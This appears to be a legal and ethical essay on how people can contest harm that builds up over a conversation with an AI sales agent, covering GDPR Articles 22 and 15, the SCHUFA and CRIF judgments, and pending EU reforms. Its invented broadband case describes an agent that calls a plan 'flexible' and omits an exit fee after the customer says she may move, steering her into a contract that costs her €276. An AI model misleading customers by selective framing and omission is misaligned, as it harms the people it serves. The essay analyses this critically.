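# Contesting harm that arises across a conversation with an AI agent

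## Why harm spread over a conversation is hard to contest

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that talks with people in ordinary language and can act on what they say, for example by changing a booking, logging a complaint or signing a customer up to a contract. The company that offers the agent to the public is its operator, whether or not it built the model. Conversations with agents sometimes leave people worse off. If one plainly false sentence caused the harm, the person can point to it. Conversation-level harm is harder to contest because it comes from the course of the conversation, and there may be no single turn (one message by the user or the agent) that explains it.

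Most rights to challenge automated systems developed around decisions that software makes or helps to make, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment. When an agent talks someone into a bad contract over a dozen polite messages, the software has made no such decision for that person to challenge.

### Contestability and redress

Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge what an automated system did and get an answer from someone with the power to change the result. Redress is the correction, cancellation, compensation or changed practice that puts the harm right. A person can get either without the other. For example, a company may agree with a complaint but pay nothing, or it may give refunds but refuse to discuss what went wrong.

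In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) examined what people want from contestability. In 2019 the Australian government had invited comments on a proposed set of ethical principles for AI, which included contestability. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published responses that touched on challenging decisions or putting them right. The respondents did not agree on what contestability is. Some saw it as a democratic right in itself, others as a tool for getting fairness, accountability or autonomy. Many thought that a right to challenge needs to come with a remedy, such as a new decision, compensation or a reversal of the effects. Most of the responses came from academics and companies, so they are poor evidence of what the public wants, but they give a decent overview of the reasons for having such a right.

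Self-determination is one reason to allow challenges. People ought to have some say in processes that significantly affect their lives, and being able to challenge those processes gives them some. European data-protection law on automated decisions goes back to the worry that automated profiling would weaken people's influence over such processes.

Contesting a decision also corrects errors, since the affected person often knows a fact that the system lacked. This distinguishes it from what computer scientists call recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains that someone contesting a decision thinks it was wrong, while someone seeking recourse accepts it as correct but tries to get a different one, perhaps by paying off a credit card and applying again.

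Contestability has a mixed record on accountability. For four years the Australian government automatically matched welfare records against tax returns and sent out debt letters that pressed recipients to prove they owed nothing. A tribunal overturned some of the debts on appeal, but the system kept running until a class action led the government to concede that it was unlawful and agree to refunds. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestability should be the last line of defence, because it puts the work on the person already harmed.

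In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) argues for contestability by design, in which developers treat the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at each stage of a system's life, not as an afterthought. At a minimum, he writes in a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), users and third parties should be able to seek human intervention effectively in a given automated decision. Almada also saw two weaknesses in the existing legal right. People often lack the information they need to use it, and it is unclear whether it covers only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. The wider reading would cover many more cases, but a customer's own choice to sign a contract would still be an odd fit.

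### A loan refusal and a conversation

Suppose a bank's scoring system turns down a loan application. The refusal has a date, a decision-maker (the bank) and an outcome (no loan). The applicant may still struggle to contest it, because she can't easily tell whether someone entered her data wrongly, let alone prove discrimination. But she knows there is a decision to challenge, and a reviewer knows roughly how to check the inputs and decide again.

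The procedure that emerges from the Australian responses assumes all of this. Somebody makes a decision, and the person affected learns of it and learns that she can challenge it. She then gets an explanation and finds a route to a review, which produces a new decision. Definitions from 2026 follow the same pattern. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look" for a person affected by an AI-backed decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that the subject of a decision should be able to trigger a review with evidence of a serious possibility of error. That threshold is generous, provided the person can say where the error was.

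The outcome of a conversation is often something the person did herself, such as accepting an offer, stopping her search for alternatives or coming to believe something. Nobody sends her a notice of a decision. The operator's instructions, the model's wording and her own questions all contribute to the outcome, and a reviewer would find no decision to remake. In *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022) noted part of this problem in healthcare, where patients have little means to contest a chatbot's advice. But the right they propose is still a right to contest or rectify an AI-enabled decision.

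People make limited use of appeals even when they know that a system has acted against them. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, in which 230 had appealed. *Designing for Contestation* reports that another 245 had not, and some of those said they did not know how to or did not expect a response. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) points out that contesting an automated system also takes legal, technical and organisational resources that many affected people lack. A person who hasn't realised that anything went wrong has to discover that before they can even try to contest it.

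### Ana's contract

In this invented example, Ana pays €40 a month for broadband on a contract she can end at any time without a fee. She opens a chat with her provider's AI agent to ask about cheaper plans.

| Turn | What happens | Taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ana tells the agent that she may move in six months. | Useful information |
| 5 | The agent calls a plan "flexible", meaning that customers can change the speed. | True |
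| 9 | The agent links to the terms, which include the exit fee. | Ordinary disclosure |
| 12 | Ana accepts €32 a month for 24 months. | Her own choice |

After six months Ana moves and leaves the contract. Under the terms, she owes €18 for each of the 18 remaining months, or €324 in total. The cheaper plan saved her €8 a month for six months, or €48. Although no sentence in the chat was false, she is €276 worse off than if she had never opened it.

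The arithmetic was available at the time. A customer who leaves after *m* months (up to 24) gains 8*m* − 18(24 − *m*) euros, or 26*m* − 432, which is positive only from month 17. But Ana said that she *may* move. If she would either stay for the full 24 months, saving €192, or leave after six, losing €276, the plan would pay off on average as long as her chance of moving was below about 41%. So the offer wasn't absurd, but she lacked the one figure she needed to think about it.

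Ana's case contains three kinds of harm. A steered commitment is an agreement or purchase that the agent's framing, omissions or pressure led the person to make, such as Ana's 24-month contract. A misunderstanding arises when the agent works for several turns from a wrong reading of what the person wants or has said. Ana cared about being able to leave, but the agent carried on as if she cared about speed. Subtle misinformation is a false belief produced by statements that are vague, selective or slightly wrong, none of them obviously false, such as Ana's belief that a "flexible" plan would be easy to leave. These harms often occur separately. A person with a false belief about a tax rule may never sign anything, and someone whom an agent keeps misunderstanding may be well aware of it and lose only an afternoon. The harms also call for different redress. A provider can cancel a contract,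 but it can only correct a false belief, and the correction may arrive after the person has acted on it.

Researchers who test AI models have a broader term, interaction harms, that covers much of this. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes these as gradual changes in people's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated interaction, even though each response may look benign on its own. It gives the hypothetical example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every reply passes a standard safety evaluation, while the student's decisions and emotional dependence drift in a worrying direction. Small biases can compound, and empathy that is harmless in one exchange can produce an unhealthy attachment when it continues. Some behaviours appear only after a few turns,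 as *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of 26 language models, also notes.

The student is hypothetical and the paper is mainly a case for changing how developers test models, so it is better evidence that such harm can escape notice than of how common it is. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that a focus on identifiable incidents can hide harm that builds up through daily use, without assuming that repeated use is harmful. Ana's twelve turns show the same pattern on a small scale, but her case is easier to argue about because the loss has a price and the relevant messages fit in a table.

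### Can permissible parts add up to a wrong?

Ana's complaint seems to be that the operator wronged her although it did nothing wrong at any particular moment. Such a complaint can be coherent, because people often add up small considerations when they reason. *Aggregation and Law* (Porat and Posner, 2012) gives the example of a dinner invitation. You are a bit tired, you would like an evening with your family and you have a lecture to prepare. None of these reasons would keep you at home on its own, but together they may.

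Courts are reluctant to combine wrongs that each fall short of a legal threshold. Suppose a seller makes misleading remarks that fall just short of fraud, and later commits a breach of contract that falls just short of material. Fraud or a material breach would entitle the buyer to rescission, in which the court undoes the contract. Here a court would typically refuse rescission because neither claim reaches its own threshold. Under what Porat and Posner call normative aggregation, the court would instead add up the weight of the two wrongs and ask whether the sum justifies the remedy. In their view, the problem is that wrongdoing usually comes in degrees while the law works with thresholds, so two near misses bring no remedy. Exceptions include the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets courts weigh together features of a contract that they would otherwise examine separately.

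If Ana's conversation works like this, turn 5 was a little vague, turn 9 disclosed an important cost in rather little detail, and the silence before turn 12 was a little convenient. None of these would justify a remedy on its own, but together they might.

Some philosophers think that when a sequence of acts seems wrong, the wrong lies in the individual acts. The philosopher Doug Portmore holds that people make moral judgements about sequences that a theory of single acts can't account for, because permissible acts don't always combine into a permissible sequence. Drinking is permissible and so, usually, is driving home, but drinking and then driving home is not. *Ethics without Act-Sequences*, a 2009 blog post, replies that this puzzle comes from describing the acts too loosely. Driving home *while drunk* is impermissible by itself. Once we describe each act together with its circumstances,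 including what the person did earlier, at least one of them turns out to be wrong, and it's hard to see what further wrong the sequence could contain.

The reply covers omissions too. If I have a duty to give to charity either at the office or at home, and I gave nothing at the office, then my failure to give at home is wrong. Work on how much morality can demand makes a similar move. Each $1,000 donation in a series may be modest even though the total is a very heavy burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes one response, which is to let what a person has already given affect what she must give now. In both cases we still judge a single act or omission, but we take the person's earlier conduct into account.

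This argument is strong in Ana's case. From turn 3 onwards, the agent knew she might move, which made the exit fee important to her. The last chance to mention the fee came just before turn 12, and a human salesperson who knew about the possible move and kept quiet would have done something wrong at that moment. It is then accurate but irrelevant that no sentence was false, because the fault was failing to mention the fee.

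The operator can answer that the agent linked to the terms in turn 9 and Ana could have read them. The dispute seems to depend on whether that link was enough. If it was, no turn is at fault, and anyone who thinks a wrong must occur in a particular turn has to conclude that Ana has no complaint. If a link is not enough once a customer has said she may move, the fault is easy to find. It seems more plausible that the link was not enough, since in turn 5 the agent had just given Ana a reason to think she needn't worry about leaving.

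Ana's may be an easy case, though. Suppose the operator runs one program to answer questions and another to close sales, and the sales program never receives turn 3. Each program now acts reasonably given the information it has, and Ana loses the same €276. The fault may be the operator's decision to build the system that way, as a defender of the single-fault view can argue, but the operator made that decision before the conversation started, and Ana's transcript would not show it.

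On a related question, Parfit first argued that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of each particular act, a claim that Petersson (2004) examines in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the view that we ever need to appeal to what several people's acts do together, but he still thought such an appeal could make sense. Two people may each do the best they can given what the other does, and still produce a worse outcome than they could have produced jointly. They then act wrongly together even though each acts rightly, just as people who are each weak may be strong together. Parfit attached no blame to the joint wrong because he thought only individuals deserve blame, and he allowed that treating a group as a moral agent might make no sense. This last doubt applies less to an operator, because an operator is one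 company answerable for every message its programs send.

*The Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin 2022) offers some tentative tests for when to judge a course of action as a unit. Its cases concern policies that affect which people will come to exist, which is remote from broadband, but the tests are fairly general. Grouping acts together is more plausible when one party has authority over them and intends them, rather than merely foreseeing them. We should also judge ten acts as a set if they produce good only when all ten happen, but individually if each produces some good. A sales conversation seems to pass these tests. The operator controls the agent's side of it, and the description, the link and the offer have a commercial point mainly because they may lead to a sale.

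### What Ana could ask for

Under either view, a reviewer has to read the whole conversation, because someone who hasn't seen turn 3 would see nothing wrong with the silence before turn 12. The views differ on what the reviewer is looking for and what the operator owes.

If some turn must be at fault, Ana has to identify an omission and show that it mattered, but she may not have to settle which turn was at fault. Porat and Posner describe a parked car that rolls downhill because the driver failed to set the brakes, turn the wheels to the curb or put the car in gear. A court can find the driver at fault without knowing which precaution was missed. The analogy is loose, since a transcript shows exactly what happened and the doubt is about which silence counts as the fault. Causation is harder to show. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that finding manipulative language in a response doesn't confirm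 that it influenced the user's decision. The same is true of a missing warning, because Ana might have taken the plan anyway and hoped to stay. If she succeeds, a natural remedy is to bar the operator from collecting a fee its agent failed to mention. She would then get back €324 and keep her €48 discount.

If the conversation as a whole wronged her, the natural remedy is to undo the sale and return her to €40 a month with no fee, which is worth €276. She needn't find a culpable message, but she does need to explain why the messages should be considered together. The operator will want to know what limits such claims, since any customer who regrets a bargain can complain about how the chat went overall. Porat and Posner concede that separate claims with separate thresholds, though they discard morally relevant information, make the law cheaper to apply and easier to obey.

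The same trade-off affects changes in practice. A fault in one turn leads to a rule that an engineer can implement within the week, such as stating the exit fee before the customer accepts. The agent can follow that rule and still steer the next customer into a bad contract by not mentioning a price rise in the second year. That omission will need its own rule after a customer has paid the higher price.

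## GDPR Article 22: a right that depends on a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, contains the best-known right to contest an automated system. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, has applied since May 2018. It gives a person the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A company that relies on an exception to this right usually has to let the person contest the decision before a human.

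Ana would benefit from such a hearing about the chat that cost her €276. But to use Article 22, she has to show that her broadband provider made a decision about her.

### What counts as an automated decision

The GDPR governs only personal data, so automated tools that use none fall outside Article 22, as Davis and Schwemer (2023) point out in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*. This is no obstacle for Ana, since her account details and her remark about moving are both personal data. Someone who asks an anonymous chatbot a general tax question may have more trouble.

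The official interpretation of the other conditions is in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection. The Working Party revised this first draft in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the revised version.

A decision is solely automated if no human is involved in taking it. The Working Party added that a company can't escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count as involved, a person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the available input and output data. Ana's chat easily meets the "solely automated" condition. The engineers who wrote the agent's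 instructions made choices about customers in general, but none of them considered Ana.

A legal effect is a change in someone's legal rights or status, including rights under a contract. The Working Party's 2017 draft gives the example of a phone company's system that automatically disconnects a customer who forgot to pay the bill. In the 2018 version, the test for a "similarly significant" effect is whether the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Ana's new contract tied her to the provider for 24 months, so if a decision by the provider produced that contract, the decision had a legal effect. The reference to choices may also help her, although a court might think €276 too small a loss to be significant.

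The GDPR does not define the remaining term, "decision". The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, quoted by Davis and Schwemer, thinks that making a decision about a person ordinarily means adopting some attitude, opinion or stance towards her. He distinguishes this from steps that prepare, support or "head off" a decision. The agent was hardly taking a stance on Ana when it described the plan as flexible. It came closer to doing so when it selected that plan for her instead of one she could leave freely.

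Davis and Schwemer argue for a wider meaning of "decision" that includes any recommendation that leads to a particular result for someone. Their example is a search tool that finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. The official signs the letter, but the tool may have determined its contents. They rely partly on recital 71, an explanatory passage at the front of the GDPR, in which the legislators wrote that a decision "may include a measure" and gave examples such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and they concede that "solely" seems to exclude nothing if every automated recommendation is a decision in its own right.

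### When the person can contest it

Article 22(2) has three exceptions, and the right to contest comes with two of them.

| Basis for the decision | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her | Obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises it | Use whatever suitable safeguards that law provides |
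| She gave her explicit consent | Obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision |
| None of these | Complain to a data-protection authority or go to court, because the decision is unlawful |

Article 22(3) sets minimum rights for decisions based on contract or consent, so a company may offer more. The legislators also mentioned an explanation of the decision in recital 71 but left it out of the article. Scholars have debated whether people have a right to an explanation, and Davis and Schwemer report that most conclude they do.

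The right to contest applies to automated decisions that the company was allowed to make. A bank, for example, may refuse loans automatically if this is necessary for its contracts, provided that a rejected applicant can reach a human. If no exception applies, the bank should not have automated the refusal.

The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are "necessary", and the Working Party read that word strictly. An automated decision isn't necessary if the company has another effective method that intrudes less on people's privacy. A human employee can make most decisions that software can, so on this reading companies can rarely be sure that the exception applies.

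### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had to determine which step counts as the decision when two companies share the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates from personal data how likely people are to repay their debts, and sends the scores to banks and other clients. A lender turned a woman down after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights of the individual factors as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions and that it only informed them. When the data-protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, the woman challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score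 was itself an Article 22 decision.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that calculating the score is itself a decision if a third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court read "decision" broadly to cover acts that affect people in many different ways. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score had serious consequences even though the bank issued the refusal. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank generally can't explain a score it didn't calculate and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made.

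The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions from the outset, rather than only giving people a right that they have to invoke. A company therefore needs an exception even if nobody objects. The Working Party had read the article the same way, but Davis and Schwemer still called the question unsettled a few months before the judgment settled it.

The judgment answers part of Almada's 2019 question about decisions that automated processing shapes but does not complete. Even with a broad meaning of "decision", the word "solely" can still limit when Article 22 applies. If a bank treats a score as one consideration among many, it does not draw strongly on the score, and Article 22 doesn't apply. Ana can take some encouragement from the judgment because the Court considered how much the automated step influenced the outcome, not only who acted last.

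### Processes with several stages

Binns and Veale described the underlying problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), two years before the judgment. They examined processes that mix manual and automated stages, and asked where in such a process the decision is made. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt gives the example of software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay. The estimate may shape an insurer's or a landlord's decision, but Article 22 doesn't protect the person because a human formally makes that decision.

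Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 applications and a manager reads only the top 20. The manager makes every hiring decision, but the other 480 applicants are rejected because of their rank. One could say that the decision was the ranking, the employer's choice to stop at 20, or the manager's choice of whom to hire. Only the last interpretation makes it seem that a human considered every applicant.

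Binns and Veale set out five complications, and locating the decision is one of them. The others also arise in conversations:

- Human input may be adequate in general and still be missing for some people. A provider may transfer any customer who asks for an employee, but Ana saw no reason to ask.
- An early automated stage can rule out results before a human being has any say. If the provider's software had removed monthly plans from the list that the agent could offer, nothing in Ana's messages would have brought one up.
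- Attention to the last step, such as Ana's acceptance in turn 12, can hide the influence of earlier ones.
- It is unclear whether an effect must have happened or need only be possible. Ana's plan leaves a customer worse off only if she moves early.

If Article 22 covers only effects that have already happened, nobody can tell during the chat whether it applies, because it isn't yet clear who will move. A company has to know in advance whether it needs an exception, which seems a good reason to count possible effects as well.

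Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can interpret Article 22 clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic processes. The court in SCHUFA resolved a relatively easy case, with one score, one recipient and one refusal. A conversation may have dozens of stages, and the person affected takes part in all of them.

### Three readings of a conversation

One way to apply Article 22 to a chat is to treat every reply as a decision. Each reply is a separate output with a time and a text, so it is easy to locate. Some replies clearly are decisions, such as when an insurer's agent with the power to reject claims tells a customer that it has rejected hers. But most replies do not change a person's legal position, and turn 5 alone would hardly have affected Ana significantly. If every reply counted regardless of its effect, the provider would need an exception and a human reviewer even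 for its agent's advice on where to put the router. This reading also splits up the conversation, although Ana's complaint is about how the turns worked together.

Another way is to treat only the act that closes the matter as the decision. Article 22 then works fairly well when an agent refuses a refund or closes an account without human involvement, since either is a decision on almost any view. Some harmful misunderstandings end this way, as when a customer asks about pausing her account and the agent misreads this as a request to leave, then closes the account several turns later. She can contest the closure, and a reviewer who wants to know why it happened will have to read the earlier turns. But a steered commitment closes with the customer's own acceptance, and subtle misinformation may have no closing act. Someone who leaves a chat with a false belief about a tax rule has no decision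 by the agent to contest, even if she pays a penalty for it a year later.

One could also treat the whole conversation as the decision. This fits Ana's complaint best, and the Court's broad reading of "decision" in SCHUFA gives it some support. The reviewer would then have to consider all the inputs and outputs, which in Ana's case means all twelve turns and whatever instructions the agent was following.

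It is hard to say what the decision was, though. If the agent would have sold Ana a different plan just as readily, it sounds wrong to say the provider decided that she should have a 24-month contract. It is also unclear when the provider decided this. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about Article 22 decisions when collecting their data, and a company can't describe a decision in advance if it consists of how a chat goes. A general notice that an automated agent will recommend contracts might meet this requirement, but it would tell customers very little.

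The prohibition creates a larger difficulty. If a whole sales chat is a solely automated decision with legal effects, the company may not hold the chat at all unless an exception applies. The contract exception may fail on the strict reading of "necessary", because human salespeople can sell broadband. Opening a chat window isn't explicit consent to an automated decision, although the company could ask for that consent first. A court that treated Ana's chat as a decision so that she could contest it might therefore make thousands of harmless chats unlawful. I expect judges to avoid that result by reading "decision" narrowly, at least for ordinary shopping.

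### When the customer makes the final choice

Even if a court assessed the conversation as a whole, the wording of Article 22 would be a problem, because it protects people from being *subject to* a decision. In SCHUFA, the bank's refusal bound the applicant whatever she wanted, but no one imposed a contract on Ana. The provider can argue that it made an offer, she decided to accept it, and it therefore decided nothing about her. On that reading, Article 22 does not cover a commitment the agent steered her into, whatever methods it used.

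Ana might argue by analogy with SCHUFA that the agent's advice was equivalent to the score and that she drew strongly on it. The analogy has a real basis, because the Court wanted to prevent a company from escaping responsibility by leaving the last step to someone else. But in SCHUFA a third party acted on the score, whereas Ana is the person the data describe. The degree of influence may also differ. Banks refused a loan in almost all cases after a low score. If one customer in ten accepts the agent's offer, the offer doesn't determine what customers generally do, although it may have determined what Ana did.

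She has a better argument from advertising. In the final version of its guidelines, the Working Party treated the choice to show someone a targeted advertisement as a possible Article 22 decision. It thought most such advertisements have too little effect to qualify, such as a fashion retailer's advertisements aimed at women of a certain age in the Brussels region. But it allowed for exceptions, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects, how the advertisement reaches them and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities. Its example was a person in financial difficulties who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, signs up and falls further into debt.

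The borrower in this example reads the advertisement and chooses to take out the loan, but the Article 29 Working Party still took the view that an automated decision had significantly affected her. If that is right, the provider can't defeat Ana's claim merely by pointing to her acceptance in turn 12. A sales agent also has more opportunity to influence people than an advertisement does, because it can adapt each message to what the customer has just written, and she may mistake its messages for customer service.

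Courts don't have to follow the guidelines. The example is also limited because the advertiser selected the borrower based on something it knew or inferred about her, while an agent that recommends the same plan to every customer makes no such selection.

Ana's case then has two possible versions. In one, the provider's software estimates from turn 3 that she will probably leave early, and picks a plan with an exit fee because early leavers pay it. This is close to the loan example, and the case for an Article 22 decision is fairly strong. In the other, the agent makes no use of turn 3 and recommends its standard plan. This version fits the chat better, because the agent carried on as if Ana cared about speed, but it makes her claim much weaker. She loses €276 either way. The transcript doesn't show which version is true, so she would need to see the agent's instructions and any profile the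 provider held on her.

### What Ana could contest

Ana could contest some things more easily than the chat itself, such as the €324 the provider charges her after she moves. If the billing system imposes this charge without human involvement, it looks like a solely automated decision with a legal effect, much like the automatic disconnection in the Working Party's draft. The provider would probably justify the charge as necessary for performing the contract, and that exception gives her the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

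The billing system used the contract, the date Ana left and the number of months remaining, all of which are correct. A reviewer who checks only these inputs will confirm the fee without looking at the chat in which Ana agreed to it.

Ana can raise the problem herself by asking the provider to waive the fee because of what happened in the chat. If the provider's agent refuses on its own authority, the refusal is a new decision, and the conversation is part of the case she made to the agent. She can ask for an employee with the power to change the result, explain that she had mentioned a possible move, and contest the refusal. A person can sometimes turn a complaint about a conversation into a complaint about a decision this way, but Ana must first have noticed the problem and connected it with the chat six months earlier.

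The provider can avoid the procedure by having an employee consider the request from the start, since the refusal would then not be solely automated. This isn't necessarily bad for Ana, who wanted a person to look at her case. But Article 22 contains no rule on when a link to the terms is sufficient disclosure, or on how misleading the word "flexible" has to be before the customer can leave without paying. The employee may hear her out, apply the contract and refuse again. Ana has to turn to consumer law to find a standard for judging the sale itself.

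A similar request would achieve less for the person with a false belief about a tax rule. She could ask the operator to correct the answer or pay the penalty, and she could contest an automated refusal to pay. But she has no contract with the operators of many chatbots, and without one, the refusal may have no legal effect on her. Whether it affected her significantly would depend on the size of the penalty and on whether she had any claim to the money.

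### Similar rights in the AI Act and UK law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when a company makes a decision based on output from a high-risk AI system. It is broader than Article 22 in that it applies even when an employee makes the decision, but it is narrower in other ways. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must have one of the uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring but not selling broadband. A person who qualifies can learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 gives her no right to have anyone reconsider it.

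The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The negotiated amendment was ready for adoption in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission's proposal did not change Article 86 but would postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the right may be of little use until those rules apply.

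The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make automated decisions more freely, and the old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. Under Article 22C, a company must give people information about any significant decision that affects them and was made without meaningful human involvement, and must let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. They no longer have to work out which exception the company relied on. This procedure is better for someone with a decision to contest, but the harm must still come from a "significant decision", so a British Ana would face the same argument about who decided.

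### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change Article 22 as well. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Its version of Article 22 sets out when a company may take automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also drop the strict reading of "necessary", so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision.

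EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. The new opening wording may matter less than EDRi fears, because the three exceptions would remain and a company would still need one of them. The change to the necessity test is more serious, because it would give many companies a legal basis that they can't be sure of today.

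The Council, in which the member states' governments negotiate, moved away from part of this. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The article was among the amendments again by the summer, though it may never have been entirely removed from them. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, appears to restore the right not to be subject to an automated decision while keeping the Commission's looser test of necessity. The draft also keeps human intervention and the right to contest for decisions based on a contract or on consent.

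The governments' ambassadors agreed the final mandate, ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier version. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes late changes on trade secrets and on obligations for small companies. The June approach to Article 22 probably survived these revisions, but its wording may have changed.

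Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations with the Council can't begin until it adopts one. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft that Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published in June, which may indicate Parliament's eventual position. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Until the institutions agree on a text, the 2016 wording remains the law.

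The June draft does not define "decision", so it would not settle Ana's dispute with her provider, but its looser test of necessity could help her indirectly. At present, a court that treated her whole chat as a decision might also have to rule that it and many other chats were unlawful. If the provider could rely on the contract exception even though a human salesperson could have done the job, the court could find the chat lawful and still give Ana the right to contest it. Companies would have more freedom to automate sales, and judges would have one less reason to interpret "decision" narrowly.

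## GDPR Article 15: getting a copy of the conversation

Ana can't tell from the chat whether the provider's software used her remark about moving when it chose her plan. By the time she moves, the messages she saw may also have disappeared from the chat window, and the operator usually holds the only complete copy.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about her, and Article 15(3) requires the organisation to give her a copy whether or not anyone made a decision about her. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, but she can count on this only for decisions that Article 22 covers. Ana can therefore get her data without settling who decided on the contract, but she probably can't insist on an explanation of the sale.

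### What the full record contains

The full record of a conversation is the transcript plus what the user did not see: the system instructions (text the operator gives the model before the chat begins), retrieved documents, stored memory, tool calls (requests the agent sends to other software, such as price lookups) and the model version.

Ana has a right to a copy only of her personal data, which means any information relating to her as an identifiable person. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), read this definition broadly. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to her, and it can be an opinion or an assessment as well as a fact. Applied to Ana's chat, the definition gives roughly these results:

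| Part of the record | Is it Ana's personal data? | What the operator may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages | Yes | Very little |
| The agent's replies | Probably, if they concern her account or affect her choice | Very little, since she has already read them |
| System instructions | Only lines about her | General sales instructions, which may be trade secrets |
| Retrieved documents | Her account file is, but the price list isn't | General documents and other customers' data |
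| Stored memory and profile | Yes, including guesses about her | Possibly the method behind a guess |
| Tool calls | Yes, where they contain her details or results about her | Internal pricing rules |
| Model version | Not by itself | The version number |

The agent's general statements are the most debatable entry. Its description of the plan in turn 5 would have been the same for any customer, so the provider could argue that it relates to the plan and not to Ana. She can answer that the agent sent it to sell her something, and that it affected what she bought.

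The profile may matter more to Ana than the transcript. The Court interpreted personal data to include information that a company produces by processing someone's data, such as an assessment of their ability to pay. If the provider's software estimated that Ana would leave early, that estimate is her personal data, and she can ask for it without showing that Article 22 applies.

### What counts as a copy

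The dispute behind the Court's 2023 judgment in case C-487/21 began in December 2018, when a man asked CRIF, a credit reporting agency, for his data and for copies of the emails and database extracts that contained it. CRIF sent him only a summary list. The Austrian data-protection authority thought this was enough, so he went to court, and the Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what "copy" means.

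The Court held that a copy is a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the personal data, so a general description or a list of categories is not enough. Because the right is to the data and not to the documents that contain them, a company has to hand over extracts or whole documents only if the person needs them to exercise her GDPR rights effectively, and it must take other people's rights into account.

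To meet this standard, Ana's provider has to reproduce her remark about moving. A table with the entries "interest: speed" and "offer: accepted" would not be enough. Ana also has a good argument for receiving the agent's replies between her messages, since a message such as "yes, that's fine" makes no sense without the question it answers.

The Court added that context is essential when a company generates data from other data, or when an empty field gives information about the person. This could help Ana if a separate sales program made the offer, because a blank field for moving plans in the program's input would be evidence that it never received turn 3.

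The provider can object that Ana wants whole documents for a sales dispute, while the Court linked access to documents with rights under the GDPR. She could reply that the GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly, and that she needs to see the exchange to check how the provider used her remark. This argument seems reasonable for the transcript but weaker for the general sales instructions. She also has no separate claim to technical details. The Austrian judges had asked whether the "information" that a company must supply electronically includes metadata, and the Court limited the term to personal data.

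### Explanations and trade secrets

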